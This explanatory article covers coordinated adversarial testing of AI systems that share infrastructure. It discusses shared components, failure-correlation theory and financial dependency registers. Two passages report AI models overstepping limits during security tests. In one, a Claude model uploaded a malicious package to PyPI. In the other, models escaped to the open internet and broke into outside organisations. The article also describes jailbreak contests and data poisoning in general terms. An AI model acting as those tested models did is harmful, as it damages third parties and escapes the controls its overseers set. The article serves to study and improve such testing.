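# Coordinated adversarial testing of AI systems that share infrastructure

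## What is tested, and what AI systems share

Coordinated adversarial testing of AI systems means attacking several of them in one planned exercise to find weaknesses that testing each separately would miss. The systems may belong to rival companies, but they have a shared component, meaning anything that two or more AI systems depend on, such as a base model, a software library, a cloud region, a type of chip or the firm that tests them before release. Developers, the organisations that train AI models, already attack their own products with help from outside specialists. Tests that cover several developers are much rarer. Finance has more experience of such tests because its regulators have long worried about many banks failing for the same reason, and much of the vocabulary comes from finance.

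A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 showed the problem on a small scale. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT went offline for part of the day, and Anthropic's competing chatbot, Claude, reportedly had trouble too (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). Both use Cloudflare, whose network delivers about a fifth of the world's websites and filters out hostile traffic.

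Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the fault the same day. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the permissions on a database. This caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. The query builds a file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to distinguish bots from people. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network. The traffic-routing software on those machines normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. For a while the network repeatedly failed and recovered, because the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

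Suppose each developer had commissioned a thorough test of its own chatbot the month before. OpenAI's testers might well have noted that ChatGPT stops when Cloudflare stops, and Anthropic's testers might have noted the same about Claude. A business that used ChatGPT and kept Claude in reserve would have had to compare the two reports to see its problem, and companies do not usually publish such reports. Its plan relied on failover, which means switching to a substitute when the usual system fails, but the substitute was disrupted at the same time and for the same reason. This is called joint failure, the failure of two or more systems under the same attack or disruption. A shared component can make it far more likely than the two separate failure rates would suggest.

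The same Cloudflare fault affected its customers in different ways. Those on the newer version of its routing software got error pages. Those on the older version saw no errors, but every visitor to their sites received a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots blocked real people. Customers on the older version who did not use the score noticed nothing. Even a complete list of Cloudflare's customers would not have been enough to predict these differences. To learn about them in advance, someone would have had to watch several customers during one fault.

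Nobody attacked Cloudflare that day. The accident is good evidence of what the file did once it was in the network, but it doesn't help us estimate how hard it would be for an outsider to put such a file there.

### Four kinds of exercise

A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the home army and red for the enemy. In cybersecurity, the team tries to break into a particular computer or network. The term is vaguer in AI. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on the subject in December 2024, describes an AI red team as testers who prompt a model repeatedly, using different strategies, until it produces something it is meant to refuse. Either kind of red-teaming can prove that a weakness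 exists but not that none does, whether it tests one system or ten.

In a stress test, firms estimate how a simulated attack or disruption, the same for every participant, would affect their services and finances. No real attack takes place. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* page lists tests of this kind for cyber attacks alongside the better-known ones for financial crises. FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes how firms that provide or use wholesale financial services modelled three versions of an attack on the settlement of transactions: a suspected one, a confirmed one and a longer one. Participants compare their estimates with an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption that a firm or authority judges bearable. A weakness of the method is that a firm unaware of one of its dependencies will leave it out of the estimate.

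A simulation exercise is a rehearsal in which staff respond to an unfolding scenario, either in discussion or on replica systems. The discussion version, usually called a tabletop exercise, tests whether people know whom to call and what they may tell one another, but shows little about whether an attack would work.

A threat-led penetration test is a covert attack on live systems by an authorised red team, modelled on intelligence about real attackers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) defines the term (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3*) and requires the larger financial firms to undergo a test at least every three years (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*). British regulators run a similar scheme, CBEST. The testers work on live systems because the regulators want to see whether a bank detects an intruder and what it does next, according to American Banker's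 *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. A pooled test is one that several firms jointly commission on a supplier they share.

### The layers that AI systems share

AI red teams have so far spent most of their effort on the model and little on what surrounds it. CSET found that most exercises examine individual models in isolation, and Majumdar and colleagues make the same criticism. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of the gap, based on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component and none reported a conventional software break-in, while none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial testers do privately. Sinha and colleagues object to this split because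 attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whatever kind of part it is. They add that parts that are each secure can still interact in ways that make the whole insecure.

Base models and training data are the deepest layer that AI systems share. Many companies that sell AI services have never trained a model of their own. These deployers build on someone else's, such as Meta's Llama, whose weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) anyone can download under a licence. A flaw in the weights can pass into every product built on them. Once an open model is released, attackers can study its weights directly, and its developer cannot repair the copies. Competing base models may also share training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama were both trained on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Someone who planted harmful text there, an attack called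 data poisoning, could in principle reach several developers at once, though each filters the archive differently and the text might survive one filter but not another.

The layer above the model is inference software, the programs that run a trained model and return its answers. Inference providers, which run models on their own computers and sell access to them, often use the same open-source packages, such as vLLM. A security hole in one of these packages would affect every provider that used it and had not yet patched it. The packages in turn depend on code from public registries, where any programmer can publish. In 2026, a Claude model under test uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main registry for the Python language. The package was online for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity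 evaluations* (2026). Those systems were ordinary computers and scanners rather than rival AI services, so the incident shows how quickly code can spread from a registry but not how many AI developers it would reach.

An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and a gateway is a service that forwards calls to APIs. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers access to models from many developers through a single API. Customers who sign up so they can switch between developers are protected if any one developer fails, but they now depend on the gateway. Cloudflare occupies a similar position in the network, one step further from the models.

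AI systems also share cloud services and chips. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from several competing developers, which look like independent suppliers to a customer even though their models are reached through the same service. For finance, HM Treasury's *The Value of Resilience* warns that growing reliance on outside suppliers, including cloud providers, can make the disruption from a cyber attack larger and more complex. Systems in different data centres can also share a chip design. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that Sinha and colleagues cite as unpatchable in general, arises from the way the processors work, so moving to another data centre with the same chips doesn't remove it.

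The testing supplier is the easiest shared layer to overlook. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes incidents, which became known that summer, in which models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all got onto the open internet and broke into outside organisations during security tests with one firm, Irregular. Irregular had set the models to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real web domain, and the test machines had internet access they should not have had. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to a single scenario, but Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, each in a different fictional setting. The common fault therefore seems to have been the internet access more than the matching name.

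A testing supplier can also leave all its clients with the same weakness by overlooking it in each client's models. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the firm Gray Swan tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. If its testers consistently miss one kind of weakness, all six developers may release models that have it.

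### Three designs that are easy to confuse

An exercise that involves several AI systems can take one of three forms, and each answers a different question.

- A repeated test puts the same attack to several systems separately, perhaps weeks apart. It shows whether they have a weakness in common. When an attack developed on one model also works on another, researchers speak of transfer.
- A simultaneous test attacks several systems at the same moment. It shows whether developers and their customers can cope when the usual substitutes are in trouble too.
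- A shared-component test attacks one component and records the effects on several of its users. It shows how far the damage spreads from that component, and why some users escape.

For ChatGPT and Claude, the two chatbots of November 2025, a repeated test might send the same manipulative prompt to each on different days. A simultaneous test might flood both with traffic at once, so that neither could take on customers leaving the other. A shared-component test would load an oversized feature file onto a replica of Cloudflare's network and observe how copies of both services behind it respond.

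Results from one test design do not carry over to another. If the same prompt defeats two models, the reason may be that their developers trained them in similar ways, so the result does not show whether they share a supplier. If both models go offline at the same time, the causes may be unrelated. Two chatbots that keep working when Cloudflare fails could still be vulnerable to the same prompt.

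Public practice is most advanced in repeated tests, or something close to them. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, an online contest in which outsiders try to jailbreak models (talk or trick them into breaking their safety rules). Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the prize money is $300,000 and the targets come from leading AI companies. According to Forbes BiH, about 15,000 security specialists use the platform. A contest lets the same attackers target several developers' models, but this is looser than testing the same attack on each model, because a contestant who beats one model doesn't have to try the same attack on the others. Without those attempts, nobody can work out how often a successful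 attack transfers.

The voluntary tests that the White House finalised in August 2026 also cover several developers, but they fall outside this topic. They measure how well a model can hack, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026), and that is weak evidence of how well the model resists attack.

Incidents that affect several AI systems at once have been discussed more than tested. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in June 2024, for which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia. OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Although several developers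 were present, the participants worked through an incident in only one AI-enabled system, whose details the agency did not disclose. OpenAI also runs preparedness exercises on various scenarios, a spokesperson told Axios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, but these are for its own teams.

As of October 2026, there is no public report of a live test of the shared-component design, in which testers attack a component that several frontier developers share and record what happens to each. One may have taken place in private, since developers keep most of their testing confidential. The public examples are accidents. In both the Cloudflare outage and the Irregular incidents, one fault spread through a shared component to several developers, and nobody was in place beforehand to measure the effects.

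Some developers already have a channel for sharing what a joint test might find. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes the agreement, and its *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared such information. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and nearly 40 other companies launched in July 2026, aims to create common standards for test environments. Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance* notes that the alliance's members take on no binding obligations, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not joined.

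## The theory of why separate systems fail together

Suppose four AI systems from four developers each fail under 10% of the attacks in a large collection. If the failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure doesn't change the odds that the others fail, all four will fail under the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A customer who used one system and kept the other three as backups would almost always have one that still worked. Engineers have long multiplied failure rates this way for hardware, whose parts tend to wear out at different times, and by the 1980s some hoped to do the same for software.

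In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method depends on isolated teams making unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Airbus by then already relied on two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. A business that keeps Claude as a backup for ChatGPT makes much the same assumption about AI developers.

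### Some attacks are harder to resist than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. For AI systems, x is an attack, and θ(x) is the probability that it defeats a system picked at random from all those that developers might have built.

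For any given attack x, the systems fail independently because their developers worked separately, so all n systems fail with probability θ(x)ⁿ. But attacks differ, so the joint failure rate over the whole collection of attacks is the average of θ(x)ⁿ. For two or more systems, this rate is larger than the nth power of the average θ, unless θ is the same for almost every attack.

Suppose 10% of attacks are strong, with θ = 0.82, and the other 90% are weak, with θ = 0.02. Each system still fails under 10% of attacks, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1. All four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.82⁴ + 0.9 × 0.02⁴, which is about 4.5%, or once in 22 attacks instead of once in 10,000. This happens even though the four developers in this example share no supplier, data or staff, because the same attacks are hard for all four systems to resist.

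The first failure is evidence that the attack is strong. Before any results come in, the chance that an attack is strong is 10%. After one system fails, that chance rises to 82%, and the chance that a second system fails rises from 10% to about 68%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the general rule in *Modelling software design diversity*. After one failure, the probability of a second is the mean of θ plus the ratio of its variance to its mean.

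Dividing that probability by the mean gives the joint failure ratio for two systems, the rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected under independence:

joint failure ratio = 1 + (variance of θ) / (mean of θ)²

If the systems failed independently, the ratio would be 1. In the example it is 6.8 for any two systems and about 450 for all four. The maximum possible ratio depends on the failure rates, because joint failures cannot be more common than single ones. Systems that each fail 10% of the time can reach a ratio of at most 10 for a pair and 1,000 for a group of four. A pair that each fail once in 1,000 attacks could reach 1,000. A ratio of 7 is therefore close to the maximum for the first pair and far below it for the second, so published ratios should include the failure rates.

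Rare failures can still be heavily dependent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population in which 98.98% of inputs caused no program to fail and even the worst inputs caused only one program in ten to fail. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion by voting would take five versions if failures were independent, but it took 17 when inputs varied in difficulty. Where θ exceeds one half, voting makes failure more likely. Under a strong attack from the example above, a majority of three systems would be wrong 91% of the time, compared with 82% for one system.

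The model has two limits that matter for AI. It describes systems drawn at random from a population, but as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out, two particular systems may have weaknesses that never overlap. Measuring θ for a given attack also requires trying it on many separately built systems, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Testers therefore have to count joint failures directly.

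The model also assumes that inputs arrive at random. That is reasonable for radar readings but not for attacks, because attackers repeat what works. An attacker who identified the strong attacks and used only those would defeat all four systems 45% of the time.

### Designs that differ on purpose

Developers might do better by deliberately working in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. Each development method gets its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the chance that both systems fail becomes:

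joint rate = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of all attacks hide instructions in long documents and half hide them in images. Method A fails under 18% of the document attacks and 2% of the image attacks, and method B does the reverse. Each fails under 10% of attacks overall, but both fail under only 0.36%, compared with the 1% that independence would predict. Littlewood writes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberate diversity makes it theoretically possible to do better than independence.

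There is less reason to expect this of today's AI systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the covariance formula to software that one AI model writes and another checks. If an underlying difficulty raises the failure rates of both, the covariance cannot be negative. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, expects models with similar training data and methods to share many failures even when different companies build them. Researchers have since measured correlated errors between language models, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) concludes that designers should measure diversity rather than assume it from the number of suppliers.

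Shared testing may make systems more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If the six developers whose models Gray Swan tests all defended against the same attacks, every model would improve, but their remaining weaknesses might overlap more.

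### One cause that disables everything

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, developers share only the problem they face. AI developers also share components, and nuclear engineers have a simpler tool for that case. A power station may have several identical pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but a flood or a maintenance error can disable them all. In the beta-factor model, β is the fraction of a pump's failures that have a cause common to all the pumps, and the remaining failures have causes specific to that pump.

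If each of four systems fails with probability Q, the common cause alone makes all four fail with probability βQ. If Q is 10% and β is only 0.1, that probability is 1%, a hundred times what it would be if the systems failed independently. Adding a fifth system hardly helps, because the common cause disables it too.

Engineers need to estimate only one number, β, and can do so from maintenance records. However, the model assumes that a common cause disables either every system or none. The table compares the models for four systems that each fail 10% of the time. With β set to 0.45, all four fail together 4.5% of the time, as in the example of strong and weak attacks, but the model underestimates how often a pair fails together.

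| Assumption | Two given systems fail together | All four fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| β = 0.45 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Strong and weak attacks | 6.8% | 4.5% |

Eckhardt and Lee similarly questioned whether the single correlation coefficient in an earlier model of software failures could capture how the chance of joint failure varies from input to input.

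Some shared components do behave in the all-or-nothing way. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software that processed a satellite catalogue and checked its results by two routes, both of which imported the same table of constants. The routes therefore always interpreted status codes the same way, and on every input, any error in one also appeared in the other. Someone found the mistakes by checking the catalogue's own documentation. By contrast, when one faulty file reached every machine at Cloudflare in November 2025, some customers lost their websites and others noticed nothing. Models of a shared component need to allow for such differences.

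The remedy for joint failures depends on which mechanism causes them. If systems fail together because they share a cloud provider, the remedy is to use different providers, not to train the models differently. The reverse is true if every model is vulnerable to the same prompt. Testers can't distinguish the two mechanisms from a count of joint failures unless they design the exercise to do so.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

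Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

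The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs, so the joint failure ratio was about ten. Larger groups departed even further from independence. Under independence, three or more versions would fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight versions failed.

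The programmers' mistakes help explain the pattern. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed these errors on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics and saw no fault in the specification. About half of the faults they found occurred in two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

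Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped devise N-version programming, objected, as did several of his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that UCLA's own more disciplined experiments had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, arguing mainly that UCLA had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote or failover plan then breaks down just as it would if the faults were identical.

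They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to UCLA's. The team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is one party's account of the dispute, but the replication is hard to dismiss. Better methods might still reduce joint failures without removing them, but they would have to be substantially better. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

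Redundancy is still worthwhile even when versions tend to fail together. According to the *Reply*, groups of three versions that voted failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, while single versions failed on 0.07%. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001%.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code. The study combined 23 models from several developers with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these shared failures involved one geometry problem. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents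 computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Comparing this ratio of 3.7 with the students' ten is misleading because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, far more than any other. A program that fails frequently will share some failures with others by chance, and this one accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 joint failures expected if failures were independent. Ratios calculated within each programming language ranged from 17 to 155. A group's ratio thus depends heavily on its members, and including one poor system can make the others look more independent than they are. Here too, voting reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, because its members had made the same mistake.

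### Why firms choose the same components

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains why firms might choose the same component even when the result is worse for all of them. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can buy. The firm that picks second takes the best remaining applicant on its list.

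If both firms use the algorithm, they share its errors. After the first firm hires the top applicant, anyone else the algorithm wrongly favours is still near the top of the second firm's list. With separate evaluators, the second firm gets an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if both kept their own evaluators. This loss can occur without an outage or attack. AI developers who each pick the most reliable cloud service or the best testing supplier may be in a similar position, since none of them suffers all the harm the overlap causes.

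In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) examined how such convergence affects the people being decided about. They use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same individuals get bad results from every decision-maker. They measure it with the joint failure ratio, applied to people instead of attacks.

In experiments on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made systems' outcomes more alike. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. These mixed results are a reason not to infer joint failure from a list of shared dependencies. The experiments are limited evidence about attacks, though, because nobody was trying to make the systems fail.

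### Failures that spread

All these models describe systems that fail under the same attack, but a system can also fail because another one has. Suppose three equal AI providers each run at 70% of capacity. If one goes down and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each must carry 70% plus 35%, or 105%. If that overload brings down a second provider, the third must carry 210%. The last two were never attacked, and they may have no supplier in common.

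With n equal providers, the survivors can absorb the loss of one only if each provider normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of capacity. For three providers the limit is 67%, and near that limit a few percentage points of extra use can turn one provider's failure into a failure of all three. In practice, providers can protect themselves by turning new customers away, but those customers then lose the substitute their failover plan relied on. A developer that tests its service against its own busiest day will not learn how much traffic its rivals' customers would bring.

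Payments between banks can also spread trouble. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, simulated a cyberattack on the American wholesale payments network. In their scenario, the attacked bank can receive money but not send it, so it accumulates funds while the banks it normally pays run short. An attack on any one of the five most active banks impaired 38% of the network on average. The damage was much greater if other banks, uncertain what was happening, held back their own payments.

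The 38% figure depends on how banks pay one another and has no direct equivalent in AI, but participants' reactions matter in AI too. AI customers who see one provider fail may all switch at once, or may stop using AI services until they know more, and the two responses put very different loads on the remaining providers.

### How much a test can rule out

Suppose a team tries n attacks on a group of systems and sees no joint failure. If the true rate of joint failure is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when q is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The team can then say with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 3/n.

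After 300 attacks without a joint failure, the upper limit on the joint failure rate is 1%. For four systems that each fail 10% of the time, that is still a hundred times the rate expected if they failed independently. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 trials without a joint failure. A serious problem takes far fewer trials to find. If all four systems fail together under 4.5% of attacks, as in the example of strong and weak attacks, a hundred trials have a 99% chance of revealing at least one joint failure.

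Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and that one in 10,000 takes 46,000. Nuclear engineers completed a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for the most demanding safety targets, no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separate systems fail independently.

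The 3/n rule also requires independent trials drawn from the attacks that the systems will face. A hundred rewordings of one jailbreak count for little more than a single trial. Red teams also drop attacks that fail and refine those that show promise, which helps them find weaknesses but makes their results a poor basis for estimating rates. Even a well-drawn sample supports a limit only for the kinds of attack it contains, not for techniques invented later.

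Repairing a program can introduce new faults, so the cautious course, according to Littlewood and colleagues, is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the trials since the repair. AI developers often change their models and safeguards, and in a joint test a change to any one system would restart the count for the group.

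## Surveys and registers of who depends on whom

A joint test needs many trials, so its organisers can attack only a few shared components. A dependency map helps them choose which ones. It records which systems use which components, what they use them for, and how quickly each system could switch to a substitute. Without a map, organisers might recruit five developers and disrupt a replica of one cloud region, then learn that only one of the developers uses it. The map needs to include what each component is used for because two companies may rent from the same cloud, one to answer customers and the other to store old files, and an hour's outage would disrupt only the first.

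There appears to be no public map of who depends on whom for AI developers. Finance has partial maps, because regulators survey firms about their suppliers and, in the European Union, require them to keep registers of technology contracts. These surveys and registers cover AI companies' customers better than the AI companies themselves.

### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times. The Bank of England published the latest results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings come from those 105. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the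 whole sector.

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the "high-materiality" systems, which firms rated as most important. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such companies, and the three largest companies selling access to models through an API accounted for 54%.

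Both kinds of dependence seem to have grown. The table compares the new results with those in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and with the figures for 2022 given in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and by Lewis Silkin.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
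| AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the top three cloud providers | – | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the top three model providers | – | 44% | 54% |

The comparison is rough because different firms took part each time and the questions changed. The 2024 edition counted "use cases" where the 2026 edition counted "systems", and their supplier categories may not match. Still, it is fairly safe to infer that the number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers grew by at least half. Wraight notes that firms reported more high-materiality systems in 2026 than in 2024, and outside suppliers' share of them rose from 35% to 53%.

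The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the high-materiality systems reported in the survey. A test that recruited only those ten would therefore reach most of those systems, but it would reveal little about smaller firms, which may have fewer staff to handle a switch.

Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of firms expect the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk within two years. 40% rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and 63% do when they look one to three years ahead. These answers show that firms are worried, but they don't help a tester decide which supplier to examine.

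Firms that use AI for different tasks can still fail together, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection both call the same model, they may stop at the same moment, and a map organised by task would not show the connection.

Comparing countries is harder still, since even two editions of one country's survey count different things. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, examined how to monitor AI dependence and the gaps in the data in its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The Bank of England contributed to the report, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial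 services* (Breeden, 2026).

### The European register of contracts

DORA, the EU law that requires larger financial firms to undergo penetration tests, also requires every financial firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. Unlike a survey, the register is compulsory, and the firm must give it to its supervisor on request. On the standard form, the firm records which business function each contract supports and how hard the supplier would be to replace. For the most important functions, it also lists the subcontractors that the service depends on.

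A tester would find those three entries more useful than anything in the British survey. But the registers are confidential for good reason, since a list of the suppliers that a country's banks cannot replace would also help an attacker choose a target.

Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the registers to designate the first critical providers, bringing those companies under direct European oversight. There are 19, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

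Figures from Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, show that Swedish financial firms rely on thousands of IT suppliers, most of which serve only a few firms each. But about one supplier in ten has at least 50 contracts spread over more than 20 firms, as Realtid's *FI* reports. A tester could leave out most suppliers and still cover those whose failure would affect many firms.

DORA also requires firms to report serious incidents, so supervisors can check whether shared suppliers actually cause them. The results depend on how supervisors count. In Sweden, 48.7% of the serious incidents that financial firms reported between April 2025 and mid-October 2026 were linked to an outside IT supplier. The ECB used a narrower test and found that about a fifth of major incidents at banks over roughly the same period began at a supplier, according to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja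 a kibertámadásokat* (2026).

Both figures are poor guides to attacks. Finansinspektionen found that internal system faults were the most common cause of incidents and that only a small share of incidents were malicious. It warned against concluding that the threat is low, because an intruder can study a system for a long time without causing an incident that anyone would report. Incident records can thus help testers find suppliers that fail often, but an attacker may prefer a supplier with no history of failures.

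### Which suppliers Britain oversees

Britain's equivalent of the European designations is the critical third parties regime. Parliament created it in 2023 and the rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no providers for 18 months. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about the delay and asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. It also wanted AI stress tests.

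The Treasury named the first four critical third parties on 10 July 2026: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the British arm of Oracle. Three regulators began to oversee them three days later (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). The four must now test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*). The regulators can demand information from them, but only about the services that matter to finance.

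Britain has designated cloud providers but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Some cloud providers also train or resell models, however. Google and Microsoft train their own, and a bank might use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, in which case regulators oversee Amazon but not Anthropic.

That could change. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if its failure would threaten financial stability. After the July announcement, the Treasury Committee said that the government might need to consider particular AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends assessing "critical AI and cloud providers". In its commentary, also titled *Financial Services AI Adoption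 Plan*, the trade body techUK takes this to include AI services sold by cloud companies and perhaps, later, frontier model developers.

Designation shows that the authorities consider a supplier important, which makes it an obvious candidate for a pooled test. Testers can infer little about a supplier that hasn't been designated. UK Finance, which represents British banks, points out that important suppliers can fall outside the regime. UK Finance also describes a scenario that a list of past outages might not suggest, in which a common provider switches off its own service as a precaution and many firms lose it at once.

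### What AI developers share with each other

No law requires AI developers to file anything like the DORA register, so outsiders have to piece together the dependencies from what developers disclose. The best-known attempt is Ecosystem Graphs, a project that Stanford University researchers began in 2023. It records datasets, models and applications, and links each one to what it was built from. Someone trying to find which models a poisoned dataset might have reached could start by following these links.

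The project covers ancestry, which is only part of the information a joint test requires. It was not designed to show which cloud region serves a chatbot's customers or which company tests a model before release. Developers of leading models also disclose little about their training data, so when the project shows no link between two models, they may share nothing, or outsiders may not know what they share.

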